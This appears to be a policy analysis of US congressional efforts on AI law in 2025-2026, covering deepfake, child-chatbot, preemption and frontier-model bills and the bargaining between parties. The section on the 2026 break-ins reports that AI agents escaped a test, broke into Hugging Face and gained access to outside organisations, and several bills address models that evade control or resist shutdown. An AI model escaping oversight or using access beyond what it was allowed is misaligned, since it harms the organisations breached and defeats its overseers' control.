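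The White House also supported the bill. The Senate first passed it in December 2024, but congressional leaders then dropped it from the same spending package as the pandemic law's renewal. The Senate passed it again in February 2025. In March, Melania Trump met Berry and other victims at the Capitol, and the next day the president told Congress he looked forward to signing the bill. The House passed it in April, and Trump signed it on 19 May.

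The DEFIANCE Act is a partial test of how much Melania Trump's campaign for the Take It Down Act mattered. Dick Durbin and Lindsey Graham's bill would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people responsible. Like the Take It Down Act, it has sympathetic victims and sponsors from both parties, and it has passed the Senate, in July 2024 and again in January 2026. The House let the first version lapse and had not passed the second by August. Trump's campaign is one difference between the two acts. Another is that the DEFIANCE Act relies on private lawsuits, which many Republicans dislike. Sympathetic victims and cross-party sponsors weren't enough to get the bill through the House, but we can't tell from this comparison which of the two differences explains why.

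### How the Senate came to vote 99–1

Cruz lost the fight that led to the biggest cross-party vote on AI. In May 2025 House Republicans added a clause to the One Big Beautiful Bill Act that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate was using reconciliation, so the clause had to affect the budget. Cruz rewrote it to require states to suspend their AI laws if they wanted a share of a new $500 million federal fund.

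Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, opposed the moratorium, but the 47 senators on the Democratic side needed four Republicans to delete it. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had reason to help because the moratorium threatened a law her state had passed in 2024 to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices. In June she and Cantwell campaigned against the moratorium with Tennessee's Republican attorney general and Washington's Democratic one.

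On 29 June Blackburn and Cruz agreed to cut the ban to five years and exempt laws on child safety and on people's voices and likenesses, as long as these laws didn't place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Cantwell and child safety groups objected that companies could use this phrase to attack the laws the deal was supposed to protect. Blackburn withdrew from the deal the next day, and she and Cantwell put forward an amendment to remove the ban entirely. The Senate approved it before dawn on 1 July, with Cruz voting in favour and only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voting against.

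State officials had made it easier for Republican senators to oppose the moratorium. Forty attorneys general from both parties had written to Congress against it in May. Seventeen Republican governors followed in late June, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas. She had been Trump's press secretary, so it was hard to dismiss her as his enemy, and she argued from states' rights, a principle conservatives already held. This made her a credible voice against the moratorium, although the governors were also defending their own powers.

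The margin exaggerates how much senators agreed. Josh Hawley and Susan Collins of Maine had also opposed the clause, so Cantwell and Blackburn needed just one more Republican. Once the clause was certain to lose, its supporters gained nothing by voting to keep it. Many of the 99 probably still wanted some limit on state laws.

Republican leaders in the House tried to put a similar ban into the defence bill later that year but gave up for lack of support. Trump then signed his executive order against state AI laws. The draft from the talks between Cruz, Klobuchar and John Thune would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, September 2026).

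Blackburn and Cantwell had an easier task than the sponsors of a new law. Some of their allies wanted strict rules for AI and others just wanted Congress to leave the states alone, but they didn't have to agree on a single rule. They also didn't have to worry about a veto, because a president can't restore a clause that Congress has left out. A coalition like this can protect the state laws that AI safety advocates have already won, but many of its members would leave if asked to support the Frontier Testing Act.

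### Chatbots and children

Apart from bills on sexual images, the AI bills that have advanced furthest in this Congress mostly concern children who use chatbots. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's GUARD Act would ban AI companions (chatbots designed to simulate friendship or romance) for anyone under 18. It would also impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots have sexually explicit conversations with minors or urge them to harm themselves, according to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from Hawley's office. The Judiciary Committee approved the bill 22–0 on 30 April. Hawley said the industry lobbied hard against it at the last minute, according to Fox News' *Hawley champions GUARD Act*.

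More than 400 parents wrote to the committee before the vote, according to Tech Oversight (2026), a campaign group. Two who signed the letter, Megan Garcia and Maria Raine, attended the vote. Their sons had died by suicide at 14 and 16, and both mothers blame chatbots for encouraging the boys to kill themselves. Tech Oversight also notes that Character.AI, a leading companion company, had already begun restricting minors' access, so the ban would affect it less than it once would have.

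Parents also put pressure on Cruz. At a rally in May, he promised them that the Commerce Committee would advance several children's safety bills, according to The Washington Times (2026). In August, the committee approved three such bills on AI by voice vote. Parents sat in the front row with photographs of their children, and Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, asked them to stand, Whiteboard Advisors' *What We're Reading* (2026) reported.

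The three bills differ greatly. The CHATBOT Act, from Cruz and Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, would require family accounts for younger children and parental consent for teenagers. Ed Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act would ban advertising to minors through chatbots and limit how long a chatbot could remember what minors said. The third bill, from Tammy Duckworth, an Illinois Democrat, and Lisa Murkowski, an Alaska Republican, would order a study of AI toys and a plan from two federal agencies, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*. A House bill from Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, would ban toys that contain chatbots.

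Senators weakened some clauses of Markey's bill and removed families' right to sue before approving it, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026). The center still welcomed the vote. Markey may have needed these concessions to get a voice vote in a committee with a Republican majority, but they make the vote weak evidence of support for his original bill.

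The sponsors also disagree about how to address harmful chatbots. The GUARD Act would ban AI companions for minors, while the CHATBOT Act would leave more of the decision to parents. The KIDS Act, which the House passed in June, would require chatbots to tell children they are talking to a machine and would add parental controls. A senator can vote for both Senate bills in committee, but Congress would have to choose between them or combine them to pass a law.

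That choice is likely to involve an argument about privacy. The GUARD Act would enforce its ban by making companies check users' ages, possibly with identity documents or face scans. Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI*, a critical article in a libertarian magazine, quotes the Electronic Frontier Foundation's warning that this could link every conversation to a person's identity. The article still considers the GUARD Act the AI bill most likely to become law. Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* reports that committee staff said they had tried to write the CHATBOT Act to survive a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment.

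### Plans for frontier models

Senators started working on frontier models before any of them introduced a chatbot bill. In autumn 2023 Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, organised nine private AI Insight Forums with Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. More than 60 senators attended the first, where the speakers included Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman. In May 2024 the four organisers published a report that recommended spending and suggested topics for committees to consider, but they did not offer a bill.

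Hickok and Rotenberg, who run a research group called the Center for AI and Digital Policy, blame the secrecy in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (2026). They had asked Schumer in June 2023 to hold public hearings, and they argue that journalists and voters couldn't follow the proposals or see why they were needed. Schumer blames Republicans for abandoning negotiations. Secrecy is probably not the whole explanation, because Nunn and Lugar won senators over at a private breakfast. Unlike Schumer, though, they gave their guests a draft and a figure to support rather than just a subject to think about.

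Four other senators did propose specific rules. In April 2024 Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, Jack Reed, a Rhode Island Democrat, Jerry Moran, a Kansas Republican, and Angus King published a framework to stop AI from helping people carry out biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber attacks. It covered models that were trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and were either general-purpose or intended for one of these fields. Developers would have to notify the government before training such a model, protect it from theft, and obtain a licence before releasing it. Companies that sold or rented very large amounts of computing power would have to report those transactions and check who their customers were.

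The senators turned the framework into a bill in December 2024, and Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, joined them as a sponsor. The Congress ended 15 days later, so the bill had no chance of passing. Romney, its best-known Republican sponsor, was also retiring. He was a poor choice to reassure conservatives anyway, because he had voted to convict Trump in both impeachment trials. Retiring may have made it easier for him to support licensing, but it also meant he couldn't spend years building support for it.

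The Future of AI Innovation Act, a milder bill, got slightly further. It would have given the government's AI testing institute a basis in law, and its sponsors included Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper and Blackburn. The Senate Commerce Committee approved it on 31 July 2024, along with the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which also had sponsors from both parties. The Senate passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act that December but never voted on the testing bill, even though the testing would have been voluntary.

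In September 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers of frontier models to give the Energy Department detailed information and take part in its testing programme before releasing a model. The bill would also require the department to give Congress options for controlling AI that greatly exceeds human abilities, including nationalisation. Reason's article overstates this provision by claiming that the department could nationalise a model it considered too risky. Still, the mention of nationalisation gives opponents an easy way to attack the bill.

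*AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that the two senators asked congressional leaders in September 2026 for a vote on it. No vote had been reported by early December. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act had 11 cosponsors from both parties by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), but was still a proposal.

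### The same sponsors with different results

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced both the GUARD Act and the Risk Evaluation Act in autumn 2025. The GUARD Act attracted 12 cosponsors, eight Democrats and four Republicans, and won a unanimous committee vote within about six months. Reason's article names only Blumenthal as a cosponsor of the Risk Evaluation Act. Because the two bills had the same main sponsors, Hawley's reputation and Blumenthal's negotiating skill can't explain the difference, though both men sit on the Judiciary Committee and may have had more influence over the GUARD Act's progress.

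Identifiable victims are probably part of the explanation. Garcia and Raine could tell senators what had happened to their children, but nobody can give that kind of testimony about a catastrophe that hasn't occurred. The child safety bills also require less of the companies. A developer would lose some customers by closing an AI companion to minors, while a failed government test could delay its most valuable product for everyone.

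The president's position also matters. Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, and his December 2025 executive order told officials to leave child safety laws out of their proposal for overriding state AI laws, so a Republican can support rules for children's chatbots without appearing to challenge him. Hawley took more of a risk by calling for new rules on AI agents. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) noted that this position put him at odds with much of his party and the White House.

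The parties also agree on some subjects other than child protection. In January 2026 the House passed two bills to help small businesses learn to use AI, which hardly anyone had reason to oppose. Crowell & Moring reports that on 9 November the Senate voted 73–25 to advance a bill that would protect households from paying for data centres' electricity. The bill is mostly about construction permits, so the vote is only weak evidence of agreement on data centres.

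Congress may pass another law on national security grounds before the end of the year. Republicans and Democrats want to use the annual defence bill to limit sales of advanced AI chips to China. Speaker Mike Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries both support the idea, according to Lau and colleagues. The push gained strength in November after a scandal over Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's contacts with a suspected Chinese intelligence asset. But support from both parties may not be enough. In 2025 the Senate put a milder measure into its defence bill, giving American buyers priority for the chips, and negotiators removed it before the final vote.

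Limits on chip exports are closer to frontier safety than a bill about toys is, because they affect who can train the most capable models, but they don't require American developers to test anything. So far, Congress has found it easier to protect children, restrict China or defend the states than to make American companies prove that their most advanced models are safe.

### After the break-ins of 2026

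In July OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained access to three outside organisations. In September, current and former employees of both companies warned publicly that AI could threaten human survival. If bills on frontier AI had needed only an incident to draw attention to them, one might have expected Congress to start voting on them in the autumn.

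The incidents helped sponsors attract attention and allies. Hawley and Blumenthal cited the attacks when they asked for a vote on their year-old bill. Ted Lieu, the California Democrat, began promoting his bill with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, which would require companies to keep a way to shut down their AI systems. Solender says the warnings revived existing proposals. Sponsors turned to bills they had already written, as Kingdon would expect when a policy window opens.

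The incidents also prompted at least one new bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, which Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced in early October. MeriTalk reports that it would extend the main federal law against hacking to people who knowingly run an AI agent that recklessly causes damage. Developers could also face civil and criminal liability if they had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions. For example, if a company used an agent to look for faults in its own network and the agent broke into a hospital's, the company and the developer could each be liable if they met these conditions.

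A liability law like this wouldn't need a federal testing staff, and its supporters could point to attacks that had already happened. But it would deal mainly with hacking and would usually apply after the damage. It would do little about a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, one of the dangers Romney's group had tried to address.

Some cross-party bills conflict, so having more of them doesn't necessarily mean that the parties are getting closer to a law. Hawley opposes exempting AI companies from antitrust law, which prevents competitors from colluding. Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, have introduced a bill that would create such an exemption so that companies could share information about dangerous models or agree to delay releasing them. George Whitesides, another California Democrat, is one of its House sponsors. Both sides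 of this dispute include a Republican and a Democrat, so another cross-party sponsor wouldn't resolve it.

The incidents did not persuade the people who could schedule votes or sign bills. Johnson indicated in September that the House would do nothing on AI before its six-week recess. Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. Solender points out that Congress tends to pass major bipartisan laws after crises. One of his examples is the 2022 gun safety law, which passed a month after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. The 2026 break-ins damaged computer systems and embarrassed companies but left no comparable group of victims. Hawley has tried to make the danger more concrete by describing an AI agent that shuts down a hospital's emergency room.

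On 19 November, Whitesides, Moran and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, launched the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which they co-chair, to keep attention on the subject. They plan to write and endorse safety bills, and to bring developers and experts to Congress quickly after an incident, according to *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus* (2026), from Whitesides's office. They also promise to help congressional offices understand AI, raise public awareness, and give members outside the main committees a way to influence policy. That last purpose could be valuable if House committees resist a select committee on AI.

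Besides its co-chairs, the AI safety caucus listed 26 founding members, seven of them Republicans. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, considers that notable because the White House opposes regulating AI. Counting the co-chairs, the caucus began with 21 Democrats and eight Republicans. It hasn't announced a pairing rule like that of the Climate Solutions Caucus, so Democrats can join without recruiting a Republican.

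The Republicans who joined look more committed than most Republicans in the climate caucus. At least three of the eight had already sponsored a bill that would bind AI companies. Moran sponsored two, one on shutting down AI systems and one on reporting incidents. Obernolte sponsored the FRONTIER Act, and Blake Moore sponsored the House version of the GUARD Act. Moore is also one of three founders from Utah, where the White House had opposed Doug Fiefia's bill.

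Eight Republicans are still far fewer than the 28 to 30 that Democrats would need to override a veto in the next House. The caucus could also struggle to keep its cross-party reputation. An Associated Press report published by WFTV, *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*, mistakenly said that three Democrats had launched it, leaving out Moran's party. Republican voters who read the report would have missed a party cue that might have reassured them. House caucuses have to register again for each new Congress, so Moran and the other Republicans must decide in January whether to stay under a Democratic majority.

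## What must be conceded to win a sponsor from the other party?

In 2026, two groups of lawmakers tried to write rules for frontier models that both parties could support. In the Senate, Amy Klobuchar negotiated with Ted Cruz and the majority leader, John Thune. In the House, Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, worked with Jay Obernolte. Both groups sought a similar trade in which Republicans would accept binding duties on the largest AI companies and Democrats would accept limits on state AI laws. By early December, the Senate talks had stalled and Trahan was rewriting the House bill without Obernolte's agreement.

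### The Senate draft

The Senate talks drew attention in the second week of September, after an Anthropic researcher resigned and said that people building AI believed it could kill everyone within the decade. Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that the senators might introduce their bill within a week, and that her sources thought no other AI safety bill had a chance before 2027.

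The draft would give developers of the most capable models a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, according to Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. Negotiators also wanted to let the government block the release of an unsafe model, though the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would stop states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks, such as an AI system helping someone design a biological weapon.

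A few days later, Reuters added that the Commerce Secretary might be able to send government auditors to test a company's products and demand proof that it was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. It wasn't clear what would count as reasonable, so a lenient secretary might have accepted almost anything. The wording could also have caused disputes as long as those over the chemical safety law.

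### Why the talks stalled

*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on 29 September that the talks had stalled. Cruz told the reporters "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill", and said any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress. His remark doesn't identify the clause that divided the negotiators, so the cause has to be inferred from other reports.

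Testing is the most likely cause. Klobuchar had said publicly that an agreement must require developers to work with government experts to test their models, and Stan described the fight in mid-September as one over who would run the tests. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, had also raised concerns. In *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, Gold (2026) presented these as part of a wider dispute over how far the bill should go. Klobuchar may therefore have had to satisfy her own party as well as Cruz.

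Anthropic's objections offer another explanation. In late October, Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to* relayed a report by the news outlet Punchbowl that the senators had been close to proposing a bill when disagreements with the company put it on hold. Anthropic wanted the bill to require public disclosures about the risks of its systems, which would have made the bill stricter. It also objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing injunction power (an injunction is a court order to do or stop doing something), and removing that power would have made the bill weaker.

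That report appeared several weeks after the talks stalled, so it may better explain why the senators failed to revive them than why the talks first stopped. It also rests on unnamed sources. If it is right, one company's objections were enough to delay a bill the Senate's Republican leader was working on. Republicans may find a bill easier to defend if the industry accepts it, as they did with chemicals.

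Lack of time also made agreement harder. The Senate expected to sit for only three weeks before the election, and the House for one. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, responded with a much smaller proposal. He planned to ask the Senate on 16 September to pass a bill requiring an AI "kill switch" controlled by companies, not the government. He said a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*). The Senate could pass a bill like Kennedy's without settling who should test models or when the government should intervene, the questions that Cruz and Klobuchar found hard.

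### Two drafts of a House bill

Trahan and Obernolte got further because they published a draft bill. On 4 June they released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft that covered jobs and education as well as frontier models. On 23 July they and two more members from each party introduced the draft's rules on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the bill went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, so it needed two chairs to cooperate.

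| Clause | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who must undergo audits | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Developers with revenue above $50 million that spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years |
| Audits | Every six months, by a licensed auditor | Every year, plus ongoing assessment of the largest developers by a licensed verifier |
| Stopping a model | Attorneys general can ask a court for an injunction | Commerce Secretary can issue an emergency order |
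| Largest fine | $1 million per violation per day | The same, but $10 million for breaching an emergency order |
| State laws overridden | Laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models | New duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports |
| How long the override lasts | Three years | No end date in the sponsors' summary |

The details of the June draft come from Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The details of the July bill come from the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) by Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

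The new threshold for audits matters most for young companies. A laboratory that had raised billions from investors but earned only $60 million would have been exempt from audits under the June draft, but the July bill would cover it once it had spent $1 billion on AI development. The July bill would exempt a profitable company that spent much less on AI. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who cosponsored the bill, praised this approach for sparing smaller innovators, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). Republicans could therefore argue that the clause protected start-ups, while safety advocates got better coverage of well-funded laboratories.

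The preemption clause changed in ways that helped each side. States had worried about the June wording because many laws affect both how companies develop a model and how they offer it to the public. If a state required chatbots to refuse certain requests from children, for example, a company might have to retrain its model and could then argue in court that the state was regulating development. In a letter of 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize" the clause in this way, Broadband Breakfast reported. The July version lists the subjects it covers and explicitly exempts laws protecting minors. But the three-year limit, the main reassurance for states in June, doesn't appear in the summary.

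It is also unclear what the July bill would do to existing state laws. The summary says that it would bar "new substantive obligations", which could mean that existing ones survive, but also that the clause is aimed at statutes such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, all of which predate the bill. Trahan's office was similarly vague in June. It said that the draft would "federalize" these laws but did not explain how that differed from preempting them. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the June draft would leave them in place, but the Future of Privacy Forum expected it to affect them more than any other state laws.

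### Trahan's revision

On 19 November Trahan published a new summary that turns the clause into floor preemption, which would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that she had not released the full text. Lau and colleagues relay a Politico report that her version would also expand incident reporting and add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

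The new preemption clause probably explains much of his reluctance, since he had presented a single national standard as one of the bill's main benefits. But Trahan changed several clauses at once, so he may have objected to the new audits too.

The midterm elections also made Obernolte's support less important to Trahan. In July, Republicans controlled the House, and she could not expect a vote on a bill they opposed. From January, Democrats can pass the bill there without him. They will still need Republican votes in the Senate, which Obernolte can't supply, though he might help persuade senators or the president. Trahan now has more reason to save her concessions for Cruz or Thune. If she strengthens the House bill first, she will also have something to give up when she negotiates with them. But Republican senators may conclude that the bill is a Democratic measure if its own Republican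 author has abandoned it.

### Who could stop a dangerous model?

The proposals of 2026 differ most in who could halt a model and how bad the danger would have to be.

| Proposal | Who decides | When |
|---|---|---|
| Kennedy's bill | The company | Whenever it uses its kill switch |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from one of three listed causes |
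| Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune's draft | The government, subject to challenge in court | Not settled |
| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Secretary, with court review afterwards | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Congress, in the law itself | Any release of superintelligence |

Suppose a verifier working under the FRONTIER Act finds that a model can evade its developer's control and could soon cause mass casualties. The verifier has 72 hours to refer the case to the Commerce Secretary, who can suspend the model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding. The company gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent. To continue the suspension, the secretary must make a full written finding, which lasts 90 days. The secretary could therefore keep a model suspended for about four and a half months before needing a new full finding. The company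 can demand a quick hearing, where the secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to court.

Anthropic's draft would use a similar threshold and the same 72-hour deadline, but the Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge before it could stop anything. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, who called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Requiring a judge's approval would protect companies from a careless or vindictive official, but it could also delay action by days when a model was already spreading through other companies' networks.

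Both proposals would stop other parts of the federal government from suspending models on these grounds. The industry has reason to want this limit, because in June the federal government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. A negotiator could present the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders to Republicans partly as a restraint on the government. Senator Tennant could make the same argument for the Frontier Testing Act, whose suspension power his colleagues will probably find the hardest clause to accept.

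### What compromise could buy

Republicans need Democratic votes to pass preemption, just as Democrats need Republican votes to pass safety rules. Jung (2026) argues in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that the administration can't displace state laws without a bipartisan deal, even though Trump declared in November 2025 that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard". The Senate's 99–1 vote against a moratorium on state AI laws supports Jung's view. Preemption failed badly when its supporters offered nothing in return, so they have reason to accept audits and incident reports in exchange for it.

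Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who cosponsored the FRONTIER Act in July, made the practical case for accepting such a deal. He called the situation "a four-alarm fire" and the bill "not perfect", but said Congress needed something that could pass and get the president's signature. OpenAI's Chris Lehane similarly called for "a bias toward meaningful action over policy perfection". OpenAI would benefit from a mild law, so his advice deserves more suspicion than Subramanyam's, but they could both be right that pushing for a stricter bill would achieve nothing.

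The president may not sign the milder bill either. On 14 September Trump said that existing powers were enough to deal with technology companies. If he would veto any binding rule, Democrats who agreed to preempt state laws to win his signature would have weakened their bill for nothing. Before offering preemption, Klobuchar or Trahan would want either some assurance that Trump would sign the resulting bill or a must-pass bill to attach it to.

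A bipartisan draft can also improve before anyone votes on it. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, said he had backed the June text so that he could help develop a better bill, and he credited researchers and civil society groups with improving it. The emergency orders are the clearest sign of that improvement. Trahan and Obernolte gave critics specific clauses to change by publishing their draft, while the Senate negotiators were still sharing theirs privately.

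### What compromise could cost

Many safety advocates thought preemption was too much to concede. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it a "generational mistake" when the June draft appeared. His group ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose it. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but said this did not justify overriding the states.

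On 16 September both groups joined 18 other organisations in a letter to the Senate, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). The signatories ranged from Public Citizen, a consumer group, to the Institute for Family Studies, which is popular with social conservatives. They set out three minimum conditions for a federal law: the government must set binding safety standards, independent auditors must examine advanced models, and states must stay free to go further.

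The July version of the FRONTIER Act meets the condition on audits. It only partly meets the condition on standards, because companies would write their own safety frameworks, subject to minimum requirements set by a new Under Secretary of Commerce. It fails the condition on state laws, but Trahan's November revision would meet it.

The July bill also sets a weak standard for acceptable risk, which the argument over preemption can obscure. Verifiers would judge whether a company had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which the summary defines as one where a model's "anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk". A company that expected its model to cure several diseases could use those benefits to justify a substantial chance of disaster. Congress removed a similar balancing test from the chemicals law in 2016. For a Democrat negotiating the bill, changing this definition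 might matter more than winning floor preemption.

States could lose rules that are stricter than the federal ones. New York's law, for example, gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident. The June draft would have allowed 15 days unless there was an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A company that discovered the theft of a model but saw no such risk would have had the full 15 days to report it, even in New York, because only the federal deadline would have applied. But other parts of the draft were stricter than state law, such as its provision for licensed auditors, which California's SB 53 lacks.

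A simple calculation shows why people who want the same safeguards can disagree about a deal. Imagine that Marlowe and Tennant have two versions of the Frontier Testing Act. The strict one would leave state laws alone and reduce risk by 100 units, but has only a 5 per cent chance of becoming law. The mild one has a 25 per cent chance and would reduce risk by 50 units, minus whatever protection is lost when it overrides state laws, *s*. The expected benefits are:

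Strict version: 0.05 × 100 = 5

Mild version: 0.25 × (50 − *s*)

The two are equal when *s* is 30, so the mild version is better only if the state laws provide less protection than that. These numbers are invented, but Subramanyam and Carson could agree on all of them except *s* and still reach opposite conclusions. The calculation also leaves out later legislation. Congress could pass a stronger bill after a mild one fails, whereas a mild law might persuade legislators that they had dealt with the problem.

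Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, have proposed a far stricter bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would prohibit releasing superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists to protect the public. Crowell & Moring notes that its definition covers systems that can, among other things, speed up AI research, get into secured systems without permission and keep running despite attempts to shut them down. The bill has little chance while Trump is president, but it could make the FRONTIER Act look moderate to Republicans. It could also lead them to associate AI safety with the left. It is too early to tell which effect is stronger, and that may depend on whether Republicans hear about the ban or the audits first.

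### Would a law from both parties last longer?

In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Obernolte and Trahan wrote that AI policy "can only be built to last if it's written by both parties". But their draft's audit and transparency duties would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

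Research on how laws fare after they pass gives the claim some indirect support. Berry, Burden and Howell (2010), in *After Enactment*, tracked federal domestic programmes created from 1971 onwards and found that they were more vulnerable to cuts and termination when the balance of parties in Congress had shifted since the programme began. Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, studied how long major laws lasted before Congress amended them. They found that political conditions helped predict this, both at the time of passage (including whether the parties shared control of government) and afterwards.

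If programmes suffer when their creators lose power, a law with creators in both parties should be less vulnerable to a change of power after an election. But neither study compared bills that had cross-party sponsors with similar bills that didn't. Divided government is a poor proxy for cross-party support, because a party that controls the whole government can still pass a law with votes from the other. Amendment also isn't always a sign of failure. Congress might amend an AI law because its threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations no longer captured the most dangerous models, and a law that nobody could update would be worse.

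Passing a law also doesn't guarantee that its duties will take effect on time. The FRONTIER Act depends on the new Under Secretary to write rules and license verifiers. The bill sets a 180-day deadline for the main rules, but the Environmental Protection Agency missed many similar deadlines under the chemicals law. The July summary doesn't mention any delay in overriding state laws until the federal rules exist. If an administration left the Under Secretary's office understaffed, companies could escape state duties for years before the federal ones took full effect. Negotiators could reduce this risk by keeping each state law in force until the federal duty replacing it took effect. Companies would then have a reason to want the federal government to meet its deadlines.

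### Acting through the states

Democrats can also avoid the trade by passing laws in states they control. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, report on new models when they release them, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. Because several leading AI companies are based in California and sell their products there, a law passed by one party in one state can affect models used across the country.

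One-party control doesn't guarantee a strong law, however. Newsom, a Democrat, had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, the year before. Its supporters, like the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, had to decide how much to concede, although the people they had to satisfy were in their own party.

SB 53 gave Congress a model to copy, and the Future of Privacy Forum found that the June draft closely followed the state laws on safety plans, public reports and incidents. The law also makes it easier for Democrats to refuse a weak federal deal, because some rules now remain in place if Congress doesn't act. And it gives companies a reason to negotiate, as state chemical rules did.

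The industry's lobbying suggests that it values a national standard highly. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws, known as preemption, would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off by 2035, nearly all of it from extra tax revenue as businesses adopted AI faster. The estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity, so it is better evidence of how much the industry wants preemption than of preemption's value to the public.

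More state laws could make a federal deal easier or harder. Each one increases the companies' need for a national standard but also gives another state something to defend. Jung expects a deal to get harder, saying in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026) that "the longer you wait, the harder it gets to do preemption". Democrats won full control of six more states in November, so the number of laws is likely to grow. If Jung is right, companies and Republicans have good reason to offer more in return for preemption now than they did in June.

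Republican states may add to the pressure. Doug Fiefia plans to bring back his Utah bill on safety plans and incident reports. At a panel on 1 December, he argued that states should keep authority over matters like fraud and children's safety while the federal government handles catastrophic risks that cross state lines. But he also opposed a three-year freeze on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His position leaves room for a narrow preemption clause like the one in the Senate draft, as long as Congress addresses the risks it takes over from the states.

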